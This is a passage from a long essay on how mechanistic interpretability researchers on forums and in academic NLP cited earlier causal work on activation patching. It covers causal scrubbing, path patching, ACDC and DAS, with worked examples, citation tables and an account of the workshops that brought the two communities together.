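Some safety researchers had a further reason to avoid academic publication. They worried that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) as an example of opposition to publishing, but Hobbhahn and Chan said there was no general answer. They said the decision depended on how much the work would help alignment compared with how much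 it would advance AI capabilities.

The comments under their post show a divided community. One commenter thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing compared with sharing work in a "local cluster". Another replied that interpretability researchers published too little for wider audiences, such as at conferences, though perhaps too many blog posts. A third, whose students at the University of Melbourne had begun working on alignment, wanted to recruit academics aggressively, arguing that they would publish something anyway, so it might as well be about alignment.

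Secrecy explains little about the missing citations. Someone who fears helping AI companies has a reason to keep new results private, but no reason to avoid reading or citing papers that others have published. Posting on a public forum also doesn't keep results secret. At most, that fear may have reduced forum researchers' contact with academics who could have pointed out earlier work.

### How unusual was the gap?

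NLP researchers neglect older work too. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the references of about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. About 62% of the cited papers had appeared within the previous five years. The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Papers had 42% more references on average in 2021 than in 2014, so the number of older works cited per paper probably fell too, but by less than the share did.

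Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared NLP with 20 broad fields using samples from a database of about 240 million papers. They averaged the age of the works that each paper cited:

| Field | Mean age of cited works, in years |
|---|---|
| NLP | 9.4 |
| Medicine | 9.5 |
| Machine learning | 9.6 |
| Computer science as a whole | 10.1 |
| Mathematics | 11.5 |
| Linguistics | 11.6 |
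| History | 14.9 |

NLP comes last, but the margins of error for NLP, medicine and machine learning overlap. Its average also depends heavily on which papers count as NLP, since Singh and colleagues earlier found a mean of only 6.0 years in the ACL Anthology.

Growth could explain the trend towards recent work, since a growing field has more recent papers to cite. But when Wahle and colleagues adjusted for this, NLP's decline from its peak shrank only slightly, from 12.8% to 10.4%. They also found declines in many other fields, which contradicts Nguyen and Eger's finding of no such trend in traditional fields such as mathematics and physics.

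An NLP author who omitted Pearl's 2001 paper would therefore have been following common practice. But recency bias can't explain why forum-based researchers missed the papers by Vig and Geiger, which came from a neighbouring community. Those papers were at most two years old in December 2022, and Singh and colleagues found that NLP papers most often cite work from the previous year.

The work that forum researchers overlooked came from a well-cited area of NLP. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around the ACL and EMNLP conferences, using a classifier to sort most of the papers by topic. Interpretability and analysis papers received more citations from outside their area than from within it. Chains of citations between other papers also often ran through them, making them the second most central group in the graph,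 after papers on large language models. In a survey of 138 NLP researchers and practitioners, 60% of those who didn't work on interpretability said it gave them research ideas. But a graph built around two NLP conferences doesn't measure how visible this work was to people who didn't attend them.

There is some evidence that machine learning researchers in general paid little attention to NLP. Saphra found that in the proceedings of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. Some of this difference must reflect the papers' topics, but it still suggests that many academics, like forum-based researchers, overlooked NLP.

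None of these studies can show how often authors omit work they should have cited. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this would require someone to judge which older papers are good and relevant enough to cite. Nobody seems to have counted references in forum posts on the same scale. The comparison makes the forum-based researchers look less exceptional, but it can't show whether they omitted relevant work more often than academics did.

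### Reading lists that began in 2021

Many newcomers found the field through a few informal guides. In April 2024, Bereska and Gavves still described the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Neel Nanda wrote several of the best-known guides. In October 2022 he published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* for people trying to enter the field, and in December *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which he hoped would become a canonical source.

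Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides often began their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, which left out both of the 2020 papers that introduced activation patching to neural networks. In his 2022 guide, Nanda separated mechanistic interpretability from the broader field partly by its culture and "research taste". He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the ROME paper, which he credited for the technique. A newcomer could easily have concluded that little outside mechanistic interpretability was worth reading.

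Nanda's other early advice to beginners also put practice first. He told them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. Those who wanted to review the literature could start from his reading list, and he said there were "not that many" papers on mechanistic interpretability. That was accurate only if the field began with the Circuits thread and excluded the work at BlackboxNLP.

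He had made some of the connections by July 2024, when he replaced the list with version 2 of *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List*. He listed causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions, causal tracing and resample ablations as other names for activation patching, and complained, "argh why can't we agree on names for things!" He also included a later method by Geiger and colleagues and suggested that readers might benefit from Geiger's different way of thinking about causal graphs.

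But the section on activation patching still left out the 2020 papers. Nanda explained that he was deliberately not following the academic norm of citing whoever introduced an idea, and that he strongly favoured recent work. This is reasonable for a reading list, since someone with two weeks to learn activation patching will usually get more from a clear tutorial than from the paper that first used it. It becomes a problem when readers treat such a list as a history of the field and copy its omissions into their own related-work sections. The 2024 list at least gave them the academic names to search for.

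### What Nanda advised in 2025

Nanda gave fuller advice in two guides, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025) and *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (September 2025), which together take a newcomer from the first tutorial to a finished paper.

| Stage | Reading and searching | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics, for at most a month of full-time work | Alternate papers with coding, and use a language model to summarise papers and answer questions | Irrelevant |
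| Mini-projects of one to five days, for two to four weeks | Return to the literature when a project reveals a gap in knowledge | Not a concern |
| Longer projects | Check whether someone has already done the work, with a language model's help | Avoid repeating work by accident, though deliberate replication is fine |
| Writing a paper | Cite the most relevant work liberally, using a language model for a quick review if necessary | Say exactly what is new and how it differs from similar work |

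In the September guide, Nanda still called it a common mistake, especially among academic types, to spend months reading papers before writing any code. Casper would presumably have preferred the opposite advice. When a reader asked how a beginner could tell whether a question was new, Nanda recommended "just not caring" at first. He wanted beginners to practise on small experiments they might never publish, where repeating old work does little harm. He expected them to check whether their questions were new by the time they reached longer projects.

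This division is reasonable, but it depends on people changing their habits at the right moment. Nanda expected the move from mini-projects to longer ones to be gradual, and encouraged beginners to write up anything interesting they found. A five-day exercise can therefore become a public post before its author reaches the stage where Nanda recommends a proper literature search.

He set no cutoff date for papers worth reading, but his recommendations still favoured recent work, and he warned newcomers against joining research fads that experienced people had already left. For a broad review he suggested Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whose authors include Geiger and Casper as well as researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A newcomer who followed this advice would find a review partly written by people from the causal abstraction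 literature, while Nanda's 2022 readers had no comparable way to find one.

Nanda's writing advice was stricter about novelty than about credit. He told authors to be extremely clear about what was new, and gave an example from his own work. Another researcher had used a nonlinear probe to show that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the state of the board. Nanda showed this with a linear probe, and had to present only that step as his contribution. Yet he didn't consider the related-work section "super important", because the main comparisons belonged in the introduction. He also disliked having to cite the first instance of a concept when later versions explained it better.

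An author can cite both the original, for credit, and the later version, for its explanation. Leaving out the original does more harm when two communities use different names for the same thing, because one citation can lead a reader to a whole literature.

David Bau's lab, which teaches interpretability at Northeastern University, puts more weight on courtesy. In its course notes, *Week 11: Writing Your Paper*, the lab teaches students to be generous to earlier researchers and to acknowledge the strengths of their research before explaining how the students' own work differs. Nanda also wanted authors to explain such differences, mainly so that readers could see what a paper added.

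Advice is weak evidence of what people do. Nanda did not claim to follow his own writing advice, especially in blog posts. The best hint about practice is his remark in September 2025 that repeating existing work was a common mistake in mechanistic interpretability. He had supervised more than 20 papers by then, so he was in a good position to notice. But this is one supervisor's impression, and he didn't say whether the mistake had become rarer since 2022.

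### Can language models find the missing papers?

Nanda thought language models left researchers with much less excuse for repeating old work. In May 2025 he recommended that authors who didn't know the relevant literature use tools such as Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. He added that reading the literature themselves was much better, though far slower, and that they should have done so at the start of the project.

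These tools could be particularly helpful when two communities use different words for the same idea. A researcher who had never heard of interchange interventions could ask whether anyone had swapped activations between inputs to test a causal hypothesis, whereas a keyword search would require knowing the right term. However, Nanda gave no figures on how often these tools find the closest precedent, and researchers who don't know the literature would have trouble noticing when they miss it.

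By 2026 some AI agents could also draft the related-work section. Nous Research's *Research Paper Writing*, a set of instructions for its Hermes agent, tells the agent to write the section without asking first, then list the papers it cited and invite the authors to add any it missed. This check works well only if the authors already know the relevant papers.

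## How did related-work sections change after 2022?

After 2022, forum-based researchers who wrote papers on activation patching usually cited both Vig and Geiger, and some explained how their own methods differed. This is hard to attribute to the complaints about causal scrubbing, though, because Redwood researchers had cited both in a paper a month before the causal scrubbing post, which cited neither.

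A citation can tell readers very little. For example, an author can list Geiger among several names after a general sentence without mentioning that he and his colleagues had tested explanations in much the same way. It therefore helps to check which related methods the authors name in each document, whether they cite Vig or Geiger, whether they cite causal inference itself (in practice, Pearl), and whether they measure a quantity from causal inference.

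### What authors cited in 2022

For an academic comparison, the first version of the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), described causal tracing in its own terms, "corruption" and "restoration". It cited Vig only in the related-work section and didn't cite Pearl or Geiger. A later version said that causal tracing measures the indirect effects of individual hidden states, and cited Pearl's 2001 paper for the term. Its related-work section still didn't discuss Geiger.

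Belinkov, who co-wrote the ROME paper, had also worked on the 2020 mediation paper and knew that literature well. Even so, the ROME team named the quantity it was measuring only in a revision. Researchers publishing outside the forums evidently gave incomplete credit for causal methods too.

On November 1, 2022, a Redwood team posted *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the indirect object identification paper, on how GPT-2 small chooses the right name to complete a sentence. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, the recipient should be Mary. The team traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. To find them, they first patched only the direct route from each head to the output, using a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. This identified heads that copy "Mary" to the output. They then patched the routes into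 those heads and found earlier heads that steer them away from "John".

Path patching let Wang and colleagues separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They didn't cite Pearl's paper on this distinction, but they did cite Vig, and described path patching as a generalisation of Vig's mediation analysis. They listed Geiger's 2021 paper on causal abstraction among four works on mechanistic interpretability, without comparing methods. Their paper has no separate related-work section.

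Causal scrubbing appeared the following month. Buck Shlegeris co-wrote both it and the paper by Wang and colleagues, which cited Geiger. Wang and colleagues also thanked three of his causal scrubbing co-authors, Ryan Greenblatt, Nate Thomas and Lawrence Chan, for feedback, though the three may have read a draft without the citation. This fits the later explanation that the causal scrubbing team knew Geiger's work and forgot to cite it.

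### Redwood's path patching paper

Four months after the causal scrubbing post, Redwood researchers described the academic work much more fully in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023). The paper extended the technique from the indirect object paper to any set of paths through a network. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill had also co-written the causal scrubbing post.

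Their hypotheses cover where a behaviour happens but not what each part computes. A researcher lists the paths that matter for a behaviour and predicts that the rest don't. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a reference input but feeds the unlisted paths a second, counterfactual input. If the prediction is right, the output should stay the same.

In the simplest case, a researcher hypothesizes that one whole component is unimportant and tests this with ordinary activation patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this test measures the natural indirect effect through that component, a term from the causal mediation literature. Vig and colleagues looked for components with large indirect effects, whereas a path patching hypothesis predicts that the indirect effect through everything unimportant is zero.

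#### How the test separates paths

The paper's running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and connections that let information skip each layer:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

The input can reach the output by four routes, because it can pass through or skip each layer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network so that each route has its own copy of the input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

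If all four copies are equal, the network behaves as usual. To test one route, the researcher changes only its copy.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ multiplies its input by ten. Let the reference input be 1 and the counterfactual input 3. The ordinary output is 10 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 33. Replacing the whole output of f₁ with its value on the counterfactual input gives 10 × (6 + 3) + 2 + 1 = 93, so the natural indirect effect through f₁ is 60. Changing only x₃, the copy that passes through both layers, gives 10 × (6 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 73, an effect of 40. The remaining 20 comes from the route that skips f₀ and enters f₁. The two effects add up here only because both layers are linear. If the route through both layers didn't matter, its effect would be 0, so the measured 40 counts against that hypothesis.

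The paper then matches its terms to Pearl's. Its reference input is his reference value, its counterfactual input is his intervention, and its unimportant paths are the ones he selects for study. It concludes that, in a deterministic setting, the output of the patched run is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect. Strictly, the effect is the difference between two terms, and the patched output is only one of them. In the example, the patched output is 73, and the effect is the difference between 73 and 33.

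Related-work sections written after 2022 cite the 2001 paper in which Pearl defined the natural indirect effect, but they date it 2013, after an online copy. A reader who relies on the date in the text could therefore think the definition was only a decade old.

#### How it scores a hypothesis

The score also borrows from Pearl. The average total effect is how far the output moves, on average, when the whole input changes from the reference to the counterfactual. The average unexplained effect is how far it moves when only the unimportant paths receive the counterfactual input. Then:

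proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

In the example, changing the whole input moves the output from 33 to 99, a total effect of 66. The hypothesis that the route through both layers doesn't matter leaves 40 unexplained, so it explains 1 − 40/66, or about 39%.

Pearl's population effects average positive and negative changes, which can cancel out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually average the sizes of the changes instead, so an increase on one input can't offset a decrease on another. Their score therefore builds on Pearl's quantity but isn't quite the same. They credit an Alignment Forum post on the pitfalls of causal scrubbing with describing the cancellation problem, so they drew on forum criticism as well as academic papers.

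The score has its own weakness, because a high score shows only that the listed paths are enough to produce the behaviour, and the network may use others too. The paper's example is a network that takes a majority vote among five identical components. A hypothesis that lists any three of them as important explains all of the network's behaviour, because three votes settle the result.

#### What the authors found with it

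Their main experiment returned to induction heads, which Redwood had studied with causal scrubbing. The network had two layers with eight attention heads each. A score of 0% means that a hypothesis does no better than assuming the two induction heads don't matter.

| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account: one first-layer head passes on the previous token | 28.2% |
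| First-layer heads also pass on information about the token at their own position | 48.6% |
| Induction heads can also match a sequence of several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| One induction head also copies tokens that have appeared before and are likely to recur | 73.5% |

The authors made the last revision after checking individual passages to see where the patched network did worse than the original. It tended to miss repeated names such as "Newport". They proposed that one head combined induction with a cruder behavior they called parroting, in which any earlier appearance of a word counts as evidence that it will appear again.

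A second experiment compared path patching with the noise that the ROME team used. Given prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N was a number, GPT-2 small usually continued with another number. Adding noise to one attention head's input reduced the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%. Giving the head a different number instead left the probability at 88.0%. The authors suggest that the head helps detect that N is a number but isn't much involved in identifying which number it is. Only the swap between two natural inputs could isolate the effect of changing the number.

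#### How the authors related their work to earlier research

In their related-work section, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues present path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Path patching involves no claims about which inputs are equivalent for a component, and it needs only two inputs per run, while causal scrubbing can use dozens.

The path patching paper compares its method with Vig's work and with several papers by Geiger. According to the paper, Vig altered components thought to matter, while path patching alters paths thought not to matter. Geiger's interchange interventions act on components rather than paths, but they are more detailed in another way, because they also test what a component represents.

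The related-work section is incomplete in the May 2023 version. The heading on causal mediation theory has no text under it, so readers have to look in the methods section for references to Pearl. The section also compares Geiger's work only with path patching, so someone who reads the paragraph on causal scrubbing won't learn that its swaps were interchange interventions.

### Citations that came before peer review

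Redwood's path patching paper and a related paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), both appeared in April 2023. The second paper introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates much of the patching needed to find a circuit. Conmy and his colleagues did part of the work at Redwood. Arthur Conmy had worked on the indirect object paper, and his coauthor Adrià Garriga-Alonso had worked on causal scrubbing.

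ACDC starts with all the connections in a network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with its value on a corrupted input and measures how much further the network's predictions move from the original ones. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. In one test on a small transformer that completes Python documentation, it recovered six of the seven important attention heads that researchers had found by hand.

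The first version of Conmy and colleagues' paper, posted on April 28, already had a paragraph on causal work. They cited Pearl's 2009 textbook as an inspiration for much research on language models, listed Geiger's 2021 paper among the frameworks that followed, and noted that Vig had distinguished direct from indirect effects. They also cited Redwood's path patching paper, but they didn't say that their own swaps were closely related to Geiger's interchange interventions.

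A revised version from October 2023 or later kept nearly the whole paragraph. The main addition was a citation of a parallel 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues on automatically testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Conmy and colleagues explained that they aimed to find the outline of an algorithm rather than verify one.

Later reviewers therefore can't have prompted the references to Pearl, Vig and Geiger, though the authors may have included them because they expected reviewers to look for them. In the revision, the authors added a statement of how the two methods differed, and readers learn more from that than from another name in a list.

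### How Nanda's credit for activation patching changed

Nanda credited the ROME paper with activation patching in his December 2022 guide. He traced the idea further back in a post on his website about work he had begun at Anthropic in early 2022.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, wanted a faster way to find important activations. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for each activation. He instead estimated the effects from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. In the notation for the natural indirect effect, with x as the corrupted prompt and x' as the clean one, the estimate is:

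Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x) ≈ (M(x') − M(x)) · ∂Y/∂M

The approximation on the right-hand side needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations a researcher wants to test. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position. The approximation works best for small changes because it assumes that the output changes linearly.

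In the related-work section, he called the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues the earliest work he had seen with "something like activation patching". He noted that Pearl's work had heavily inspired it, and said he first came across the technique in the ROME paper. This is a sensible way to give credit, since it separates where he learned the idea from who used it earlier. The section doesn't mention Geiger. The wording may have changed since 2023, because authors can edit posts on their own websites.

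Later that year, Nanda supervised or co-wrote work that gave the academic names more prominence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) cited Vig in the abstract and gave "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for activation patching. The introduction added causal mediation analysis to the list of names and cited Pearl's 2001 paper. The paper also cited Geiger's 2021 paper, but in a general description of mechanistic interpretability rather than as a source of the technique.

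Zhang and Nanda also credited earlier authors with particular design choices. They traced the use of noise to the ROME paper, and replacing a word with a similar one to Vig and to the indirect object paper. The choice affected their results when they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, with noise producing peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did. Someone who credited only ROME with activation patching might not have realised that an earlier paper had used another form of it.

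One of their measures is also a familiar causal quantity under another name. They divide the change produced by a patch by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

This is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the earlier France and Italy example, it would be 3/9, or a third. Zhang and Nanda call it a normalised patching effect.

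In April 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) listed the technique's other names in its opening sentence, including interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. The paper also notes that its "destination" prompt, whose activations a researcher overwrites, is called the "base" in papers on interchange interventions. This helps readers move between the two literatures.

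Heimersheim and Nanda then cited 24 works that had used variants of the technique, including Vig's and three of Geiger's. The list doesn't show who introduced what, and Pearl isn't in their references. The oldest work listed is a 2019 paper by Soulos and colleagues on how networks represent structure. Heimersheim and Nanda don't claim that Soulos came first, but the entry suggests that the history may go back further than the 2020 papers by Vig and Geiger.

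Nanda credited more earlier researchers over time. He added Vig and Pearl in one work and Geiger in the next, although he dropped Pearl from the 2024 guide. Personal contact may explain some of the change, since he and Geiger were co-authors on an October 2023 paper about how language models represent sentiment.

### The documents compared

The table compares these works with the causal scrubbing post. For the two posts, the entries describe only the related-work sections. The last column gives the main quantity each team measured or recommended.

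| Work and date | Type | Related methods named | Vig or Geiger cited | Pearl cited | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, first version, February 2022 | Academic paper | Mostly its own vocabulary | Vig | No | Effect of restoring an activation |
| Meng and colleagues, later version | Academic paper | Earlier causal analyses, including Vig's | Vig | Yes | Indirect effect |
| Wang and colleagues, November 2022 | Paper | Causal mediation analysis | Both | No | Effect along chosen paths |
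| Redwood's causal scrubbing, December 2022 | Forum post | Causal tracing | Neither | No | Performance recovered after swaps |
| Nanda, 2023 | Website post | Causal tracing and causal mediation analysis | Vig | Yes | Estimated effect of a patch |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, April 2023 | Paper | Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions | Both | Yes | Natural indirect and path-specific effects |
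| Conmy and colleagues, April 2023 | Paper | Path patching and causal frameworks | Both | Yes | Change in predictions when a connection is removed |
| Zhang and Nanda, September 2023 (January 2024 version) | Paper | Causal tracing, interchange interventions and causal mediation analysis | Both | Yes | Patching effect |
| Heimersheim and Nanda, April 2024 | Practical guide in paper form | The same three, plus resample ablation | Both | No | Logit difference preferred |

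All five papers by forum-based researchers, including the one that predates causal scrubbing, cite both Vig and Geiger, but neither of the two posts cites both. The ROME paper, included as an academic comparison, cites only Vig.

Citing Pearl and using his concepts don't always go together. Wang and colleagues built their method around the difference between direct and indirect effects without citing him. Conmy and colleagues cited his textbook but didn't describe the changes in predictions they measured as effects in his sense. Only the path patching paper cites Pearl's definition and explains how it applies to the paper's measure.

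### Posts and papers by the same people

Forum researchers may have learned from public criticism, or they may cite more when they write papers. Comparing posts and papers by the same people helps separate these explanations.

Researchers sometimes left earlier work out of forum posts even when they knew about it. Redwood's researchers cited Geiger in a paper in November 2022, omitted him from a post in December, and cited him again in a paper the following April. The November citation shows that they didn't first learn about his work from the comments under the post. In April 2024, Nanda and Heimersheim cited Vig and three of Geiger's papers in their guide. That July, Nanda left Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers out of the activation patching section of his forum reading list, and explained that he was deliberately not giving credit in the academic way.

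Geiger is in the references of the indirect object paper, the path patching paper and ACDC, but is missing from the causal scrubbing post. The acknowledgements show that Stephen Casper gave feedback on all four, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because someone who knew the literature read the papers but not the post.

A paper's conventions give authors an extra reason to look for earlier work and cite it, but authors who care about that work can also discuss it in forum posts. Nanda credited Vig and Pearl in a post that didn't need a referee's approval. Jenner and colleagues compared causal scrubbing with Geiger's method in a June 2023 forum post, in more detail than any of these papers.

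The main evidence that researchers learned a lesson about citing earlier work is that they wrote more about Geiger. In November 2022, Redwood only listed him among other names. By the following spring, its researchers were explaining how his method differed from theirs. The public reminders in between may well have encouraged this fuller discussion.

But the two papers also had different purposes. Wang and colleagues were mainly explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 small, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were presenting a general method, which gave them more reason to compare it with others. A revised related-work section in the causal scrubbing post would have been better evidence that Redwood had changed its habits, but the authors never added one.

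These works are also a hand-picked and rather narrow sample. Seven of the eight come from Nanda or from researchers connected with Redwood, so a few people's habits could account for most of the pattern. All eight concern patching, where the overlap with academic work was most visible. They are also well-known works by experienced researchers, and newcomers who learned the technique from a tutorial might be more likely to miss its origins.

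The comparison also ends in mid-2024 and includes no reports from Anthropic, so it can't show whether the fuller citations lasted or spread to the largest laboratories. A stronger test would randomly sample forum posts that use activation patching, from before and after December 2022, and match them with papers on the same subject. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that by 2023 several prominent forum-based researchers knew the academic precedents and cited them in papers, but less consistently in posts.

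## Which workshops and joint projects connected the groups?

The fuller citations of 2023 coincided with more personal contact. Between May 2023 and December 2024, researchers from the safety and NLP communities appeared together on the programmes of at least five meetings, and some of them wrote papers together. This contact may have improved citation. But the organisers may already have known and cited each other's work, so it matters whether the meetings or the citations came first.

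### The meetings of 2023

The earliest of these workshops and projects was a mechanistic interpretability conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on May 6 and 7, 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it was invitation-only, but also cite it as an example of a safety-community meeting where established natural language processing researchers spoke.

Little else about the meeting seems to be public. In *Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2023), one of the speakers, proposed using mathematical proof to keep advanced AI under control, which has little to do with activation patching. There is no obvious record of anyone discussing missing citations at MIT.

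Seven months later, the NLP community invited the newcomers to its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, held in Singapore on December 7, 2023. The six organisers, including Yonatan Belinkov, listed mechanistic interpretability among the topics. According to the proceedings, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023), they accepted 29 full papers and 17 shorter abstracts from 66 submissions. Of the two invited speakers, Zhijing Jin talked about causal methods in NLP, and Antoine Bosselut talked about moving from mechanistic interpretability to "mechanistic reasoning".

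Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger both had papers on the programme. Nanda's Othello paper, written with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, was in the morning session. In the afternoon, Geiger's group presented a test of GPT-4's explanations of individual neurons in a smaller model.

The day ended with an hour-long panel. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the organisers had invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to it, and that the panel discussed the divide between the communities. Nanda conceded that his community had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with specialised NLP venues. His own paper that morning was an exception. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't mention whether the panel discussed citations.

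The safety nonprofit FAR.AI published a short talk by Geiger dated two days after the workshop. In Geiger (2023), *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, he defined an interchange intervention and told his listeners, "You also might know it as activation patching." His safety audience could then find the academic papers by searching for "interchange intervention."

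He also claimed, in what he called a hot take, that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within the framework of causal abstraction. He said the field needed benchmarks so that researchers could tell whether their methods were improving, and he later helped build one. He didn't complain about missing citations.

### The ICML workshop and its organisers

In July 2024, Lawrence Chan and Atticus Geiger organised ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* with Nanda, Fazl Barez, Mor Geva, Kayo Yin and Max Tegmark. Chan was the first-named author of causal scrubbing, and Geiger had developed the theory that the causal scrubbing team forgot to cite. ICML's page for the workshop doesn't list Geiger as an organiser, but the workshop's website and Nanda's announcement do.

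In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, Nanda (2024) called the event the first academic workshop on the subject. This is true only of workshops devoted entirely to mechanistic interpretability, since BlackboxNLP had invited papers on it the year before. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted 93 papers, and the organisers of a later Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop put the number of submissions above 140, more than twice as many as BlackboxNLP had received in its sixth year.

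David Bau and Asma Ghandeharioun spoke in Vienna, and Chris Olah spoke by video. The panelists were Geiger, Naomi Saphra, Arthur Conmy and Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI.

The call for papers described "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with slightly different notation and terminology. In a list of methods related to activation patching, the organisers cited Vig's mediation paper, Geiger's interchange interventions, causal tracing, path patching and causal scrubbing. The causal scrubbing post of December 2022 had mentioned only one of the other four, causal tracing, in its related-work section. The organisers didn't cite Pearl or anyone else from causal inference itself.

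The workshops did little to enforce good citation. Reviewers judged papers partly on originality and novelty, but the organisers told them they didn't have to read the references or appendices. Reviewers who knew the literature could still notice a missing precedent in the main text, but the others had no particular reason to look for one.

Two of the five prize-winning papers dealt with problems in causal analysis. Aaron Mueller, an NLP researcher, received an honourable mention for a paper on what researchers miss when they test one change at a time. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce an answer, changing one has no effect, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Third prize went to a paper that applied statistical hypothesis tests to circuits. The paper was a rare partnership, with co-authors including Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked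 on causal scrubbing, and David Blei and Maggie Makar, whose research includes causal inference.

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, NEMI (2024), was a regional meeting for academic and industry researchers. Its organisers included Bau, Tegmark and several of their younger colleagues. According to the NEMI schedule, Tegmark moderated a panel on AI safety, and Bau moderated one on the state of the field with Belinkov, Wattenberg and Byron Wallace. Attendees presented 21 posters. No talk had causal inference in its title, though a few posters were about finding circuits.

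Nanda and Geiger appeared together again at the end of the year in *Panel Discussion* (2024), at a NeurIPS workshop on interventions in large models. The other panelists were Fernanda Viégas and Jacob Steinhardt.

### A dispute about patching part of an activation

The closest exchange between the two groups was an argument over distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and his colleagues introduced in 2023. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's entire activation, which is a long list of numbers. But a network may store a piece of information as a particular combination of those numbers, which corresponds to a direction in space. DAS uses training to find a direction along which replacing the activation's value makes the network behave as a simple causal model predicts.

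Let h(x) be the activation on the original input, h(x') the activation on the other input, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives:

h_patched = h(x) + (v·h(x') − v·h(x)) v

Patching an activation along a direction v changes only the activation's component along v. In a forum post, *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching of Arbitrary Subspaces* (2023), Lange, Makelov and Nanda, who supervised the other two, warned that such a patch could mislead. The three then wrote a paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which cites Pearl, Vig and Geiger and gives "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching.

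#### How a patch can mislead

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units:

h(x) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

If the original input is 1 and the other is 5, patching the third unit changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), so the output becomes 5, as it should. The two inputs also differ by 4 in the first unit. Patching along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two units equally, spreads this difference over both units. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

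The second patch succeeds even though neither of the units it changes normally carries the signal. It uses a difference in a unit that doesn't affect the output to activate a unit that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

They expected this to happen often in the MLP layers of transformers, which process each position in the text separately. In GPT-2 small, such a layer expands its activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions must therefore be disconnected, meaning they have no effect on what comes next.

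#### What happened in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", which GPT-2 small solves partly by tracking which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this information in an MLP layer that, according to the original circuit study, seemed to contribute little to the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

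They measured success by how much a patch reduced the model's preference, in logits, for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction removes the preference on average, and a larger one makes the model prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
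| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
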